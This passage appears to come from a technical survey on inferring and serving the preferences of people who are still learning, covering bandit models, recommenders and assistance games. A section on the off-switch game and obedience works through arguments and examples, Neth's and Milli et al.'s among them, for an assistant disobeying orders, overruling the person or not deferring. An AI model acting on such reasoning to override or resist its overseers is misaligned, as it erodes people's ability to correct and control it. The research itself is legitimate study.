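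That calculation needs the rewards, which the experimenter knows but the diner's assistant does not. If each of thirty meals could be good or bad, there are more than a billion possible histories, and many of them would explain the same bookings.

People can also learn too fast to leave much evidence about the worse option. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a task in which 60 people played ten games, choosing between two buttons 30 times in each. By the tenth choice, they were picking the better button about 85 per cent of the time. If they improved steadily until then and stayed at that level, they tried the worse button about six times per game. Someone who saw all six payoffs would still typically misjudge the worse button's value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

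The observer would also need to know how people decide to give something up. If the diner uses a threshold, as most people in Zid and colleagues' card experiment seemed to do, dropping the Greek restaurant shows only that it fell below that threshold. The method for elimination learners would misread this as evidence of the gap between the Greek and the Italian. People who tend to repeat their last choice would keep going to a bad restaurant for longer, so it would look better to the observer than it was to them. People who avoid uncertainty would leave a good one early, which would make it look worse.

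The methods also assume that each option's average reward stays the same. In a study by Liu and colleagues, readers rated some comics genres differently depending on the order in which they read them, so a diner who drops the Greek restaurant after ten visits in a row may just be tired of it. If the diner was forming a preference during those months, the methods would still produce an estimate, even though there was no settled value to estimate.

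Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their model, which assumes that a person's estimates become exact in the long run. They leave more realistic learners for future work. For now, the order in which a person abandons options is probably safer evidence than the size of the gaps, because it depends less on the details of the rule.

The closest thing to a test on human decisions is *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021), which studies how doctors' views about allocating donor livers have changed over the years. It models a decision-maker who is unsure how much each feature of a patient and an organ should count. For each organ, the decision-maker draws one set of weights from their current beliefs, chooses noisily among the patients according to those weights, and then updates their beliefs. The observer sees the features and the decisions,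 but not how the decision-maker judged the results.

The algorithm first estimates the true weights and the starting beliefs together, then the paths the beliefs could have taken from there to produce the decisions. A second version assumes only that people's behaviour changes smoothly, without specifying how they update their beliefs. A health authority that told doctors to give more weight to two factors could use the method to check whether they had done so for both.

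Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to both real transplant data and simulated data. Transplant records do not include what the doctors believed, so the inferred beliefs can be checked only in the simulations, where the true beliefs are known. The records also combine the decisions of many doctors, who were learning which transplants work. Testing the diner's case would require one person's choices over time, along with ratings that the observer sees only after making its estimate.

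## Can a recommender learn from a user who is still learning?

An observer can learn only from what a person happens to try. The assistant in an assistive bandit can also override the person's choice, for example by booking a different restaurant from the one a diner asked for. Most recommenders, such as video apps and restaurant guides, fall between the two because they can suggest options but the person decides. A diner who turns down a suggested restaurant learns nothing about it.

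### Learning from yes and no

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies an assistant that recommends one of K options each round. If the person accepts, they find out how much they enjoy the option, but the assistant sees only that they accepted.

The person keeps an average for each option and allows a margin of error on either side of it. In the simplest version,

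margin = √(2α × ln n / n_i)

where n is the number of recommendations the person has accepted so far, n_i is how many of those were for option i, and α is their willingness to explore. They reject an option only if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of another option's range. Suppose α is 1, the diner's enjoyment varies by about one point from meal to meal, and they have eaten 25 times at each of two restaurants. Each margin is 0.56, so they reject the Greek restaurant only if its average is at least 1.12 points behind the Italian's.

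An acceptance therefore tells the assistant little, since the person accepts anything that is not clearly worse. A rejection tells it more but may be a mistake, because the diner's few meals at that restaurant may have been unlucky ones. When α is 1, the chance that an average is out by more than its margin is at most about 2/n, which falls only as fast as the person's total experience grows. The assistant cannot tell which rejections are mistakes. It can only make sure that the person has enough experience before it relies on any of them, and Yao and colleagues' method does this in two phases:

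1. The assistant recommends one option until the person rejects it, then moves on to the next. Once the person has rejected every option, it starts again with all of them. This continues until the person has accepted about 2K/δ recommendations, where δ is the error probability the assistant is aiming for.
2. The assistant then recommends whichever remaining option the person has accepted least often, and drops an option for good the first time they reject it. The last one left is its answer.

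The number of recommendations grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the error probability. In an ordinary bandit, where the learner sees the rewards, it grows only with log(1/δ). Cutting the error probability from 10 to 1 per cent multiplies 1/δ by ten but only doubles log(1/δ). The number of recommendations also depends on how many options there are and how close they are in value.

Yao and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. They construct two situations with different best options, where the person's answers are identical with probability at least 2δ until they have accepted nearly 1/δ recommendations. An assistant that stops earlier must therefore pick the wrong option with probability at least δ in one of the situations. For other values of α, the required number of accepted recommendations grows as δ^(−1/α), so people who are more willing to explore need less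 preparation, though they take longer to reject the worse options afterwards.

The researchers simulated 1,000 problems for each setting. The table shows the results with 20 options, an error target of 1 per cent and a gap of half a point between the best two options.

| Method | Average number of recommendations | Found the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' two phases | 4,017 | 100% |
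| Track-and-stop, a leading method for ordinary bandits | 3,223 | 94.7% |
| EXP3, designed for payoffs that can change arbitrarily | 4,017 | 73.7% |
| Recommend all options equally, then pick the most accepted | 4,017 | 47.6% |

4,017 recommendations would take 11 years at one a day. Yao and colleagues suggest treating an option as a category, such as a type of video, which people can sample much faster. The 1/δ factor is also a worst case. In simulations of people who explored less (α = 0.8), the prescribed preparation led to 29,895 recommendations, but a much shorter preparation needed 1,651 and still found the best option 99.9 per cent of the time.

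### When a good item keeps being turned down

The diner who gave up on the better restaurant too soon will also turn it down whenever the assistant suggests it, and so never corrects the mistake. If the assistant interprets these rejections as dislike, it recommends more of what the diner already knows, which leaves them even less able to judge the rest. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, call this a vicious circle.

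The person in the 2021 model eventually accepts a neglected option without help, because the margin on it widens as they accept other things. Someone who goes by averages alone would keep rejecting it. After one meal at a restaurant, the margin is 2.1 when the diner has accepted 10 recommendations in all, and 3.7 when they have accepted 1,000.

The 2022 model makes fewer assumptions about how people explore. It describes each item by d features, and θ* gives the weight of each feature. In every round, the assistant offers two items. The person picks one using their current estimate of θ*, then improves that estimate based on how much they enjoy the item. The assistant sees only which item they pick. Its regret is the total amount by which both offered items fall short of the best item.

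The person judges an item well only if they have tried similar ones. If V is a matrix that adds up the features of everything they have tried, their uncertainty about an item with features x is

uncertainty = √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

Suppose dishes vary on two scales, from mild to hot and from sour to sweet. If the diner's experience amounts to 100 dishes on the first scale and one on the second, their uncertainty is 0.1 for a hot dish and 1 for a sweet one. With high probability, their estimate of an item's value in round t is off by at most a constant times t^γ times their uncertainty about that item. When choosing, they may also add or subtract a bonus of up to about that size, so the model covers people who are curious, cautious or inconsistent.

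The number γ measures how slowly the person learns and how far their choices can stray from their estimates. If they try all kinds of item about equally often, their uncertainty shrinks as 1/√t, so their error shrinks as t^(γ − 1/2). A hundred times as much experience then cuts the error to 10 per cent of its earlier size when γ is 0, but only to 63 per cent when γ is 0.4. When γ is 1/2, the error need not shrink at all.

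### Narrowing down the person's preferences

Suppose first that the person knows θ* exactly. The assistant can then find it with an ellipsoid search, which keeps track of an ellipsoid that must contain θ*. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions.

1. The assistant starts with a ball that contains every possible θ*.
2. It offers two opposite items, such as a hot, sweet dish and a mild, sour one. The person's pick shows on which side of a plane θ* lies.
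3. The assistant discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.
4. It chooses the next pair so that the new plane passes through the centre of the ellipsoid, and so that the line between the two items lies in the plane of its two longest axes.
5. It repeats this until the ellipsoid is as thin as a needle. The needle's direction is the estimate of θ*.

Step 4 is needed because shrinking the volume is not enough. A completely flat disc has no volume but still contains many different directions. With five features and θ* of length 1, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.11 after 200 choices and 0.015 after 300.

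A person who is still learning chooses based on their current estimate of what they want, which may be wrong. The assistant therefore has to move the plane back by a safety margin and discard less of the ellipsoid. If the margin is too large compared with the ellipsoid's width, the new ellipsoid is no smaller than the old one, and the choice doesn't help the assistant.

The assistant can tell whether an answer would help before it asks, because it knows what the person has tried and has a limit on how wrong they could be. If not, it offers a pair that teaches the person something. Both items consist mostly of what the person knows best, but one adds some of what they know least and the other subtracts it. A diner who has eaten plenty of hot food but little that is sweet or sour gets a choice between hot-and-sweet and hot-and-sour. Whichever they pick, they learn about the sweet-sour scale.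 After a set number of rounds, the assistant stops asking and recommends the item that looks best.

Yao and colleagues prove that the regret over T rounds is at most of order d² × T^(1/2 + γ), apart from logarithmic factors. A rough calculation, ignoring d, shows where the exponent comes from. If the assistant spends T₀ rounds asking and teaching, those rounds add regret proportional to T₀, and its estimate is then wrong by about T^γ/√T₀. The proof assumes that the set of items has a smoothly rounded edge, so a small error adds regret proportional only to its square, and the later rounds together add about T × T^(2γ)/T₀. The two amounts are equal when T₀ = T^(1/2 + γ). As γ approaches 1/2, asking and teaching take up almost all the rounds, and regret grows almost in proportion to T.

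The 2022 paper proves only that no method can improve on √T, which leaves a gap when γ is above zero. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap by proving that the growth of regret with T is the best possible. But regret in its lower bound grows with d rather than d², so another method might still handle many features better.

In the 2022 paper's simulations, three existing methods for learning from pairwise choices did worse than the new one. Two failed because they treat a person's errors as independent of that person's history. The third performed adequately when the simulated person had broad experience but badly when that experience was uneven.

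The teaching step works because the person has to take one of the two items, but a real diner could refuse both. The method also needs items covering almost every mix of features, which a video app may have but a street of restaurants does not.

### Suggestions that are too hard to judge

People also turn down good suggestions because checking them is too much work. A programmer might reject a large rewrite that would improve their code and accept a small fix they can check in a minute. In the model of Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, the assistant proposes a new version of something, and the person either adopts it or keeps the current one. With an effort that grows as the square of the distance between the two versions,

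P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × distance²)))

The gain is how much better the new version is for the person, ρ is how hard they find it to evaluate changes, and κ is how decisively they respond. The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which κ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the gain equals the distance. The last column gives the Fisher information about ρ, a standard measure of how much one answer reveals about it.

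| Distance | Gain | Effort | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

A person's response to a small proposed change hardly depends on ρ, and they will almost certainly reject a huge one, so the most informative proposals lie in between. Zhu and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that the person is more likely to reject the most informative proposal than to accept it. An assistant that only tries to get its suggestions accepted will therefore be slow to learn how much the person can evaluate.

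They tested this with simulated people and a planner that looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what each possible answer would reveal. In one task, the person wanted to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant had five proposals to get them there. When evaluating proposals took a lot of effort, the planner succeeded in 51.5 per cent of 200 runs. A planner that estimated the person's evaluation effort but looked only one step ahead succeeded in 21.5 per cent, and one that did not account for that effort never succeeded. When evaluation took less effort, the two-step planner had no advantage.

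In a second task, the assistant could make two proposals, and the person liked both possible goals but preferred one. The planner always began with a less attractive intermediate step, because the person's answer would indicate which goal they preferred. It reached the preferred goal 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn. Since the other goal was nearly as good, the average value of the outcome rose only from 4.54 to 4.73.

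The simulated people followed the same formula that the planner assumed, so the results show what the planner gains when its model is right. They also knew what they wanted and found only the checking difficult. When someone who is still learning rejects a proposal, they also miss the experience they would have had by accepting it, so deliberately making proposals they will probably reject could slow their learning.

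### When tastes drift

In all three models, θ* or its equivalent stays fixed. The 2021 method permanently drops an option after a single rejection in its second phase, and the 2022 method eventually recommends the same item in every round, so neither would detect a later change in the diner's tastes.

Some methods allow for changing preferences. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gives algorithms that learn from pairwise choices when preferences switch S times. With K options and T rounds, their regret is of order √(SKT), so quadrupling the number of switches doubles it. Saha and Gupta show that this order is the best possible. But their model assumes that choices always reflect the person's current preferences, however new those are.

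Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, prove that an assistant that does not adapt keeps losing reward at a steady rate after a user's preferences shift. They also point out that tastes often change only in part. For example, someone who begins to prefer long answers to short ones still wants them to be accurate. Their method raises its uncertainty again only for the features on which its predictions were surprisingly wrong.

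They tested it on ratings that 1,500 people gave to replies from 21 language models, with simulated drift. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. But it needs a numerical rating of each chosen reply, which the people in Yao and colleagues' models never give.

Recommendations can themselves cause a person's preferences to drift. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) models a person whose chance of picking each item on a menu depends on their past picks, with recent ones counting most. The assistant cannot generally do as well as if the person picked the best item every time. Even if it puts that item on every menu of k items, someone who likes them all equally will pick it only one time in k on average.

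*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models tastes that move towards any recommended item the person already likes a little. If an assistant keeps recommending one such item, the person's tastes come to match that item, so the assistant's regret can be low even if it never learns what the person liked best at the start.

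## Does an assistant still have reason to defer to someone unsure of their own preferences?

Unlike a recommender, an assistant that makes the bookings itself could overrule a diner who is wrong about a restaurant. A well-known result about assistance games is that the assistant should let the person decide, but the proof assumes that the person knows what they want.

### The off-switch argument

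*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives an assistant three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to the person, though the assistant is unsure what U is. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

A person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of the other two options, and is more if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. The assistant gains from leaving its off switch alone because a person who knows U presses it only to prevent a loss. An assistant that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and does worse on average if the person might make a mistake.

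*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5, only slightly more than the 40 from booking outright.

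### When the person may judge wrongly

Now suppose the assistant could sign the diner up for a season at a supper club. It thinks the club is worth +10 to the diner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so signing up at once is worth 2. The diner has never been to a supper club and judges correctly with probability q. If the assistant defers, the diner accepts a good club with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring is worth

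0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

Deferring has an expected value of 6 if the diner is always right, but it is better than acting on the assistant's best guess, which has an expected value of 2, only if q, the probability that the diner is right, is above 0.6. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size, deferring is better only if the person is more likely to be right than the assistant's best guess.

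If q is 0.55, deferring is worth 1.5, so the assistant does better to sign the diner up without asking, which is worth 2. But if one trial evening would raise q to 0.9, deferring afterwards would be worth 5. The trial is therefore worth up to 3 to the diner.

The diner might refuse the trial. If diners answer that question as they would have answered the original one, 49 per cent of them never go, and the arrangement is worth about 2.8 instead of 5, which is still better than acting at once. An assistant that books the trial without asking gets the full 5, so overruling the diner about the trial makes it worth deferring to them on the larger decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The toddler cannot judge the driving and will not learn to on the way, whereas the diner lacks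 only experience, which the assistant can provide.

A single q also doesn't show which kind of mistake is more likely. A greedy diner who has given up on a new restaurant may be wrong, but one who still goes after many visits is almost certainly right. Even a poor learner's judgement can be useful evidence, though. With the same odds of a good meal as before, the assistant should overrule a diner who has given up only if it was more than 70 per cent sure beforehand that the new restaurant was better.

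### How much error deference can survive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the gain from deferring to an error-prone person when the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Compared with the best alternative,

gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises on average for each extra unit of U. The person overrules the assistant when they stop an action it expected to be good or allow one it expected to be bad.

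Let μ be 2 and σ be 10. A perfect judge has a responsiveness of about 0.039 and overrules the assistant 42 per cent of the time, so the gain from deferring is 100 × 0.039 − 2 × 0.42, or about 3.1. If the person's estimate of U has a random error, the gain stays positive until the standard deviation of that error reaches about 40, four times the assistant's own uncertainty. If the assistant is more confident, with μ equal to 10, the gain disappears once that standard deviation reaches about 9.

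The assistant can therefore still have reason to defer to someone whose answers contain a lot of error, as long as those answers depend to some extent on what the option is worth to them. Someone with no experience of an option may give the same answer whatever it would be worth to them. Their responsiveness is then zero, and under the formula the assistant has no reason to wait for the answer. Waiting would be like leaving the decision to chance, which is never better than choosing the option with the higher average value.

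The noisily optimal model assumes that people make bigger mistakes less often, so it makes learners look more reliable than they are on important matters. The diner is wrong about the supper club because they have never been there, and that mistake is no less likely if the club would transform their life than if it would be mildly pleasant.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of irrational people. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the earlier paper unrealistically represents an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. Someone still learning what they want usually chooses imperfectly but better than chance, and improves over time.

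### Should the assistant follow orders?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same question when a person who knows θ gives orders repeatedly. In each round the person orders an action, and the assistant either obeys or does something else. The best assistant works out the average θ implied by all the orders so far and takes the action that is best for that θ. Milli and colleagues prove that on average this assistant never does worse than one that always obeys. The best assistant always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake.

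The more often the person makes mistakes, the more the assistant can eventually gain by disobeying, though it learns their preferences, θ, more slowly from worse orders. In the long run, it obeys only correct orders. It in effect uses the person's usual judgement to correct their occasional mistakes.

This works because every order in the model reflects the true θ plus some noise. A learner's orders reflect what the learner believed at the time. If the diner wrongly believes the familiar restaurant is better, the assistant keeps acting on that mistake, much as one that counts requests does. After nine orders for the familiar restaurant, it would overrule the diner's next eight orders for the new one. An assistant that obeyed would have let the diner find out that the new restaurant was better the first evening they ordered from it.

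Milli and colleagues warn that an assistant with a wrong model of the person can do worse than one that always obeys. When the model lacked some features that mattered to the person, the assistant obeyed less than it should have. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the assistant obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards models with more features and towards obedience. What the person has tried so far is plausibly a missing feature of this kind, because it explains orders that would otherwise look like mistakes.

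### Philosophical objections

Neth argues that an assistant might not defer even to a fully informed person, for two reasons. First, the assistant may not value learning. The off-switch result is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Someone can rationally refuse free information if they give extra weight to the worst outcome, because the information might be misleading, or if they suspect that they might update wrongly. A sophisticated assistant would probably suspect this of itself, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

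Neth's second reason is that the assistant may misread the person's answer. Suppose the assistant mistakes Alice's yes for a no, or the reverse, with probability ε. When the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 from booking at once if ε is more than about 1.2 per cent. When the range is −40 to 60, the assistant should defer unless ε is more than about 31 per cent. An assistant that is already confident Alice will want the hotel should therefore defer only if it almost never misreads her answer.

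The same calculation applies when a person is still learning what they want. In Neth's example, Alice knows whether she wants the hotel, but the assistant may mishear her. If she had never stayed in an expensive hotel, she could say no clearly and be wrong about what she wants, and hearing her more accurately would not correct that error.

Benavoli and colleagues reply to several of these objections. They account for imperfect answers by modelling a person who sometimes states the wrong preference. To address the objection about exact updating, they ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. The assistant never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate, but it sometimes did when it tracked its uncertainty with any of three approximate methods, which gave similar decisions. The researchers accept that how an assistant will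 update its beliefs is an open problem, and that the guarantees fail if the person and the assistant hold different beliefs about the world. The two will ordinarily hold different beliefs when the person is still learning, since the assistant may know how most people react to an option that this person has never tried.

### People who cannot rank the options

Some people hesitate because their aims conflict, and no experience would resolve the conflict. Benavoli and colleagues propose modeling such a person with several utility functions instead of one. The person prefers one option to another only if it does better on every function, and has no preference if neither option does. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

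Suppose a diner cares about taste and health. The Italian restaurant scores 8 for taste and 3 for health, and the Greek one scores 5 and 7. When made to choose, the diner weighs the two aims on the spot, and the weights vary a little from day to day. If the weight on taste averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the diner chooses the Italian restaurant about 61 per cent of the time. But if one restaurant were clearly better on both, the diner would choose it every time.

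An assistant that assumes a single utility function would treat these reversals as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that if such an assistant is also certain of the person's preferences, it never defers, even though the person has done nothing irrational. They point out that companies usually train chat assistants on forced choices of this kind, where raters must pick one of two answers even if they think neither is better.

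If the person can decline to rank the options, part of the original result holds again. When the person makes no mistakes, no other choice serves all of their aims better than deferring does. This guarantee is weaker than the original because there may be no best choice when aims conflict. When the person makes mistakes, whether the assistant should defer depends on the case, as before.

Incomplete preferences can describe a customer who has no view on matt or gloss cupboard doors. But the person in this model knows how every option scores on every aim, so the model covers conflict between aims and not ignorance of how well an option meets them. The set of aims is fixed, so the model cannot show how a customer comes to prefer matt. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the person keeps the current option unless the new one is better on every aim. Someone who followed that rule while still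 learning what they want would turn down many options they needed to try.

### Planning and teaching

To judge how reliable the person is, the assistant needs beliefs about both what the person would like and what the person believes. It may be fairly sure that the diner would enjoy the new restaurant and equally sure that the diner thinks otherwise. These extra beliefs about the person's beliefs make planning much harder.

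When a person knows θ, the coordinator in the planning theorem has few rules to choose from. With three possible tastes and two possible requests, there are only 2³ = 8. If the person is still learning, a rule must specify a request for each private history. Five meals that could each be good or bad make 32 histories, which allow 2³² rules, more than four billion. If only the number of good meals matters, there are six cases and 64 rules. The assistive bandit avoids choosing among so many rules by fixing the person's learning rule in advance.

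Uncertainty about one's own preferences is a bigger problem for teaching. In the office-supplies game, making one of each signals an almost balanced taste. A person who has no idea which they prefer would also make one of each, because they would guess that paperclips and staples are worth the same. An assistant that expects to be taught mistakes this uncertainty for near indifference and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. If the person's true θ is 0.9, 90 paperclips would have been worth 81, and a person who knew their θ would have got them by making two paperclips.

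### What the 2026 results cover

Two papers from 2026 make assistance games much easier to solve, but both require the person to know what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show when the assistant can learn exactly what the person wants from a single action. In their example, a person and an assistant each have one block to add to a small structure. The person may want shape A, which needs both blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants B can start by placing a block in either position.

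If the person puts a block at the side, an assistant that reads this literally raises its probability that they want A from b to 2b/(1 + b). If it starts at 0.2, it reaches only one third and builds B. If it starts anywhere below one third, nothing the person does will get them A. An assistant that expects to be taught concludes that a block at the side must mean A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, which leaves no doubt.

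By the theorem, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies for the whole game if each goal has its own signal and sending the signal carries no penalty. This holds in the limit where both players reason perfectly. The calculation is fast, and its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of actions.

Now suppose the person is 60 per cent sure that they want A. Putting a block at the side is still their best move, and the assistant then becomes certain of A. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can change a probability of exactly one, so the assistant stays certain of A even if the person sees the half-built shape and realises that they wanted B. Reading actions as deliberate signals gives an informed person more control, but it may give a learner less.

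The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues handle a long series of rounds in which the person's preference can change each time. The person's algorithm uses all their earlier preferences to compute which pair of strategies would have served them best, and it switches strategy rarely so that the assistant can adapt. The assistant's algorithm learns a separate response to each of the person's actions. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce each switch, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many.

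Someone still learning their preferences could not carry out the person's half of this, because it requires an exact record of what they wanted in every past round and of what every other combination of actions would have been worth to them. The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If θ includes the person's current beliefs about their tastes, as it does in Carroll and colleagues' model, then θ depends on what the assistant has let them try and is not fixed in advance.

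Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, without that condition, the person and the assistant can keep falling short of the best fixed pair of strategies chosen in hindsight, however long they play. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person can send only two signals, and the pair score a point whenever the assistant names the right preference. In every round, the pair will convey at least one of the three preferences with probability at most one half. An opponent who watches their play and always picks that preference holds them to an average of at most half a point per round. The best fixed pair of strategies would have scored at least two thirds of a point per round, so they fall short by at least a sixth of a point per round. With five preferences and four signals, the same argument rules out even the guarantee of 63 per cent of the best fixed pair's score.

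When a person is still learning what they want, the assistant's choices affect their beliefs, but usually by making them more accurate. Their case therefore falls between a guarantee that requires preferences to be unaffected by play and an impossibility proof that requires them to work against the assistant. Chan and colleagues' result on scheduled trials covers a learner, but only one who follows a fixed rule in a world where nothing except the learner's own experience carries over between rounds. No theorem yet covers a learner who adapts to the assistant, or establishes when an assistant should defer to someone whose judgement depends on what it has let them try.

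## Should an assistant predict what people will like or let them find out?

If an assistant can predict better than the diner whether they would like the supper club, it could skip the trial evening and choose for them. A restaurant app with records of thousands of diners may be able to predict which of two restaurants a newcomer will like before they have eaten at either. It is then not obvious why the newcomer should have to try them to find out.

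### What each side claims

Predicting what people will like saves them time comparing options and should help them avoid some bad meals. It also draws on what similar people liked, and together they have tried far more than one person could.

The argument for letting people find out what they like is that they keep what they learn. A diner who has learned that they dislike rich sauces can use that knowledge at a wedding or in a foreign city, where the assistant may know nothing about the menu. They can also tell the assistant when it misjudges their tastes, which is harder for someone who has only eaten where it sent them. And people may value understanding their own tastes even when it doesn't change their choices.

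### Twenty evenings at two restaurants

Suppose the diner will eat out 20 times and would like only one of two restaurants. An evening there is worth 1 to them and an evening at the other is worth 0. The assistant correctly predicts which restaurant they would like for 80 per cent of diners.

A diner who follows the prediction every time gets 20 good evenings with probability 0.8 and none with probability 0.2, an average of 16. A diner who ignores it, tries both restaurants once and then returns to the one they liked loses a single evening and gets 19. The third possibility is to start with the predicted restaurant and switch if it disappoints, which gives on average

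0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 19 = 19.8

Most of this comes from the freedom to switch. A diner who chose the first restaurant by tossing a coin, and switched if they disliked it, would average 19.5, so the prediction adds only 0.3. Whether prediction spares people bad evenings also depends on switching. Following the prediction blindly leads to four bad evenings on average, trying both restaurants leads to one, and following the prediction but switching after a bad evening leads to 0.2.

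Many people would put up with 20 evenings at a tolerable restaurant, but few would if it were bad. Suppose the worse restaurant is pleasant, and the diner can tell that it isn't their favourite only by comparing it with the other. If the assistant's first suggestion is wrong, the diner enjoys the meal, sees no reason to switch and never visits the better restaurant. This diner's average number of evenings at the better restaurant falls from 19.8 back to 16.

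A different problem arises if meals vary from night to night. Suppose the diner enjoys 70 per cent of meals at the better restaurant and 30 per cent at the worse one, and permanently settles on a restaurant after one meal at each place they try. The table shows the average number of evenings at the better restaurant in each of the three cases.

| What the diner does | One meal settles it | The worse restaurant is tolerable | Meals vary |
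|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prediction every time | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Tries both, then chooses | 19 | 19 | 13.6 |
| Starts with the prediction, free to switch | 19.8 | 16 | 14.1 |

When meals vary, the diner who blindly follows the assistant does best, because the other two often leave the right restaurant after one unlucky meal. A diner who knew how often the assistant's predictions were right could do better still. Given the prediction, the odds are four to one that the suggested restaurant is the right one, and one bad meal there lowers them only to about 1.7 to one. This diner should switch once bad meals there outnumber good ones by two.

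### What similar people liked

The 80 per cent is an assumption, and a real assistant's accuracy depends on how well other people's experience predicts this person's. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Stars*, using an online market for paid tasks. Participants could take a safe option or pay to enter one of two celebrity quizzes, where their earnings depended on how well they did. In one version, the same quiz was easier for everyone. In the second version, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. Participants arrived one at a time in groups of 30, and some saw the average star rating that earlier arrivals had given each quiz.

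Ratings raised earnings when one quiz was better for everyone. When the better quiz depended on age, ratings made no difference because the average combined the ratings of two groups with opposite needs. The first people to arrive also had a lasting influence, since later arrivals tended to follow their ratings whether or not they were the same age. Hiding the ratings until a quiz had five of them reduced these differences between groups but did not raise average earnings.

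Two changes did raise earnings. One was showing each person only the ratings from their own age group. The other was replacing the ratings with a personal recommendation from an algorithm that used the person's age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. Similar people were therefore a good guide, but only once the market sorted people by the characteristic that mattered. The experimenters knew which one that was because they had designed the quizzes around it. An assistant predicting whether someone will like a restaurant has to find out which characteristics matter.

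Among people who took the quiz that suited them, those who followed the algorithm also earned less than those who saw ratings from their own age group. Bohren and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's training data, which came from people who had chosen a quiz without advice. Those people are not typical of the people a recommendation persuades. Similarly, reviews of a Thai restaurant come mostly from people who already wanted Thai food, so they may mislead an assistant about someone who would never have gone without a recommendation.

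### Do recommendations replace exploration?

A prediction would replace exploration if people accepted it without further thought, but could add to it if it made them curious. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence from MovieLens, a non-commercial website that suggests films but does not show them. The study followed about 1,000 users for six months. For each user, it randomly divided the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into three similar groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. For some films in the first and second groups, it showed users only the title and poster and asked how much they expected to like the film and how sure they were. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group.

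On the paper's preferred estimate, users watched 3.2 per cent of the films in the first group, 1.4 per cent of those in the second, and 1.2 per cent of those in the third. Drawing attention to a film therefore had little effect on its own, but recommending it increased viewing further. Recommendations worked partly by making users curious. Users opened the details page for 5.7 per cent of recommended films, compared with 1.2 per cent of films that the site only asked about.

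On average, the recommendations did not make users any surer how much they would like a film. Users who had been very unsure became surer, but only by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opening a film's details page was associated with a larger drop in uncertainty, about 0.055, but users chose which pages to open, so the pages may not have caused the drop.

Aridor and colleagues also looked at whether learning about one film carried over to others, which the case for discovery depends on. Users were surer about a film if they had already watched similar ones, but having received recommendations for similar films made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that experience teaches people something general about their tastes and advice does not. But people who have watched many thrillers may have known their opinion of thrillers from the start, so the pattern does not prove that watching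 made them surer.

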